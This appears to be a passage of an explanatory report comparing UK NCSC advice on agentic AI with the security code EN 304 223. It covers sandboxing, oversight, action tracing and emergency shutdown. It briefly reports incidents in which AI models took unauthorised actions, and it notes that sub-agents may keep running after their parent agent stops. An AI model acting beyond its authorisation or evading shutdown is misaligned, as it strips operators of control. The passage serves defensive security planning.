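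The NCSC issued interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice recommends sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access, and that formal guidance will eventually replace it. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, organisations should also be able to trace each action to a particular system or user, and to shut an agent down quickly in an emergency.

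The code's closest provision to a shutdown rule is 11.1.1, which covers contingency plans and applies only to Developers. NCSC guidance published in May is stricter than the code about when to use an agent at all. An agent "is not ready for deployment" if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions, according to the guidance, as quoted by DIGIT. Provision 3.1.3 of the code instead lets an organisation weigh such a risk against its own risk tolerance and the cost of controls.

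The NCSC still treats the code's content as a foundation. Its guidance on agents refers readers to EN 304 223, according to CyberMaterial's *NCSC Releases Agentic AI Security*. An organisation that runs agents should therefore follow the code and add the controls the code lacks, including a tested shutdown procedure. The test should cover sub-agents, because they may keep running after the agent that started them stops.
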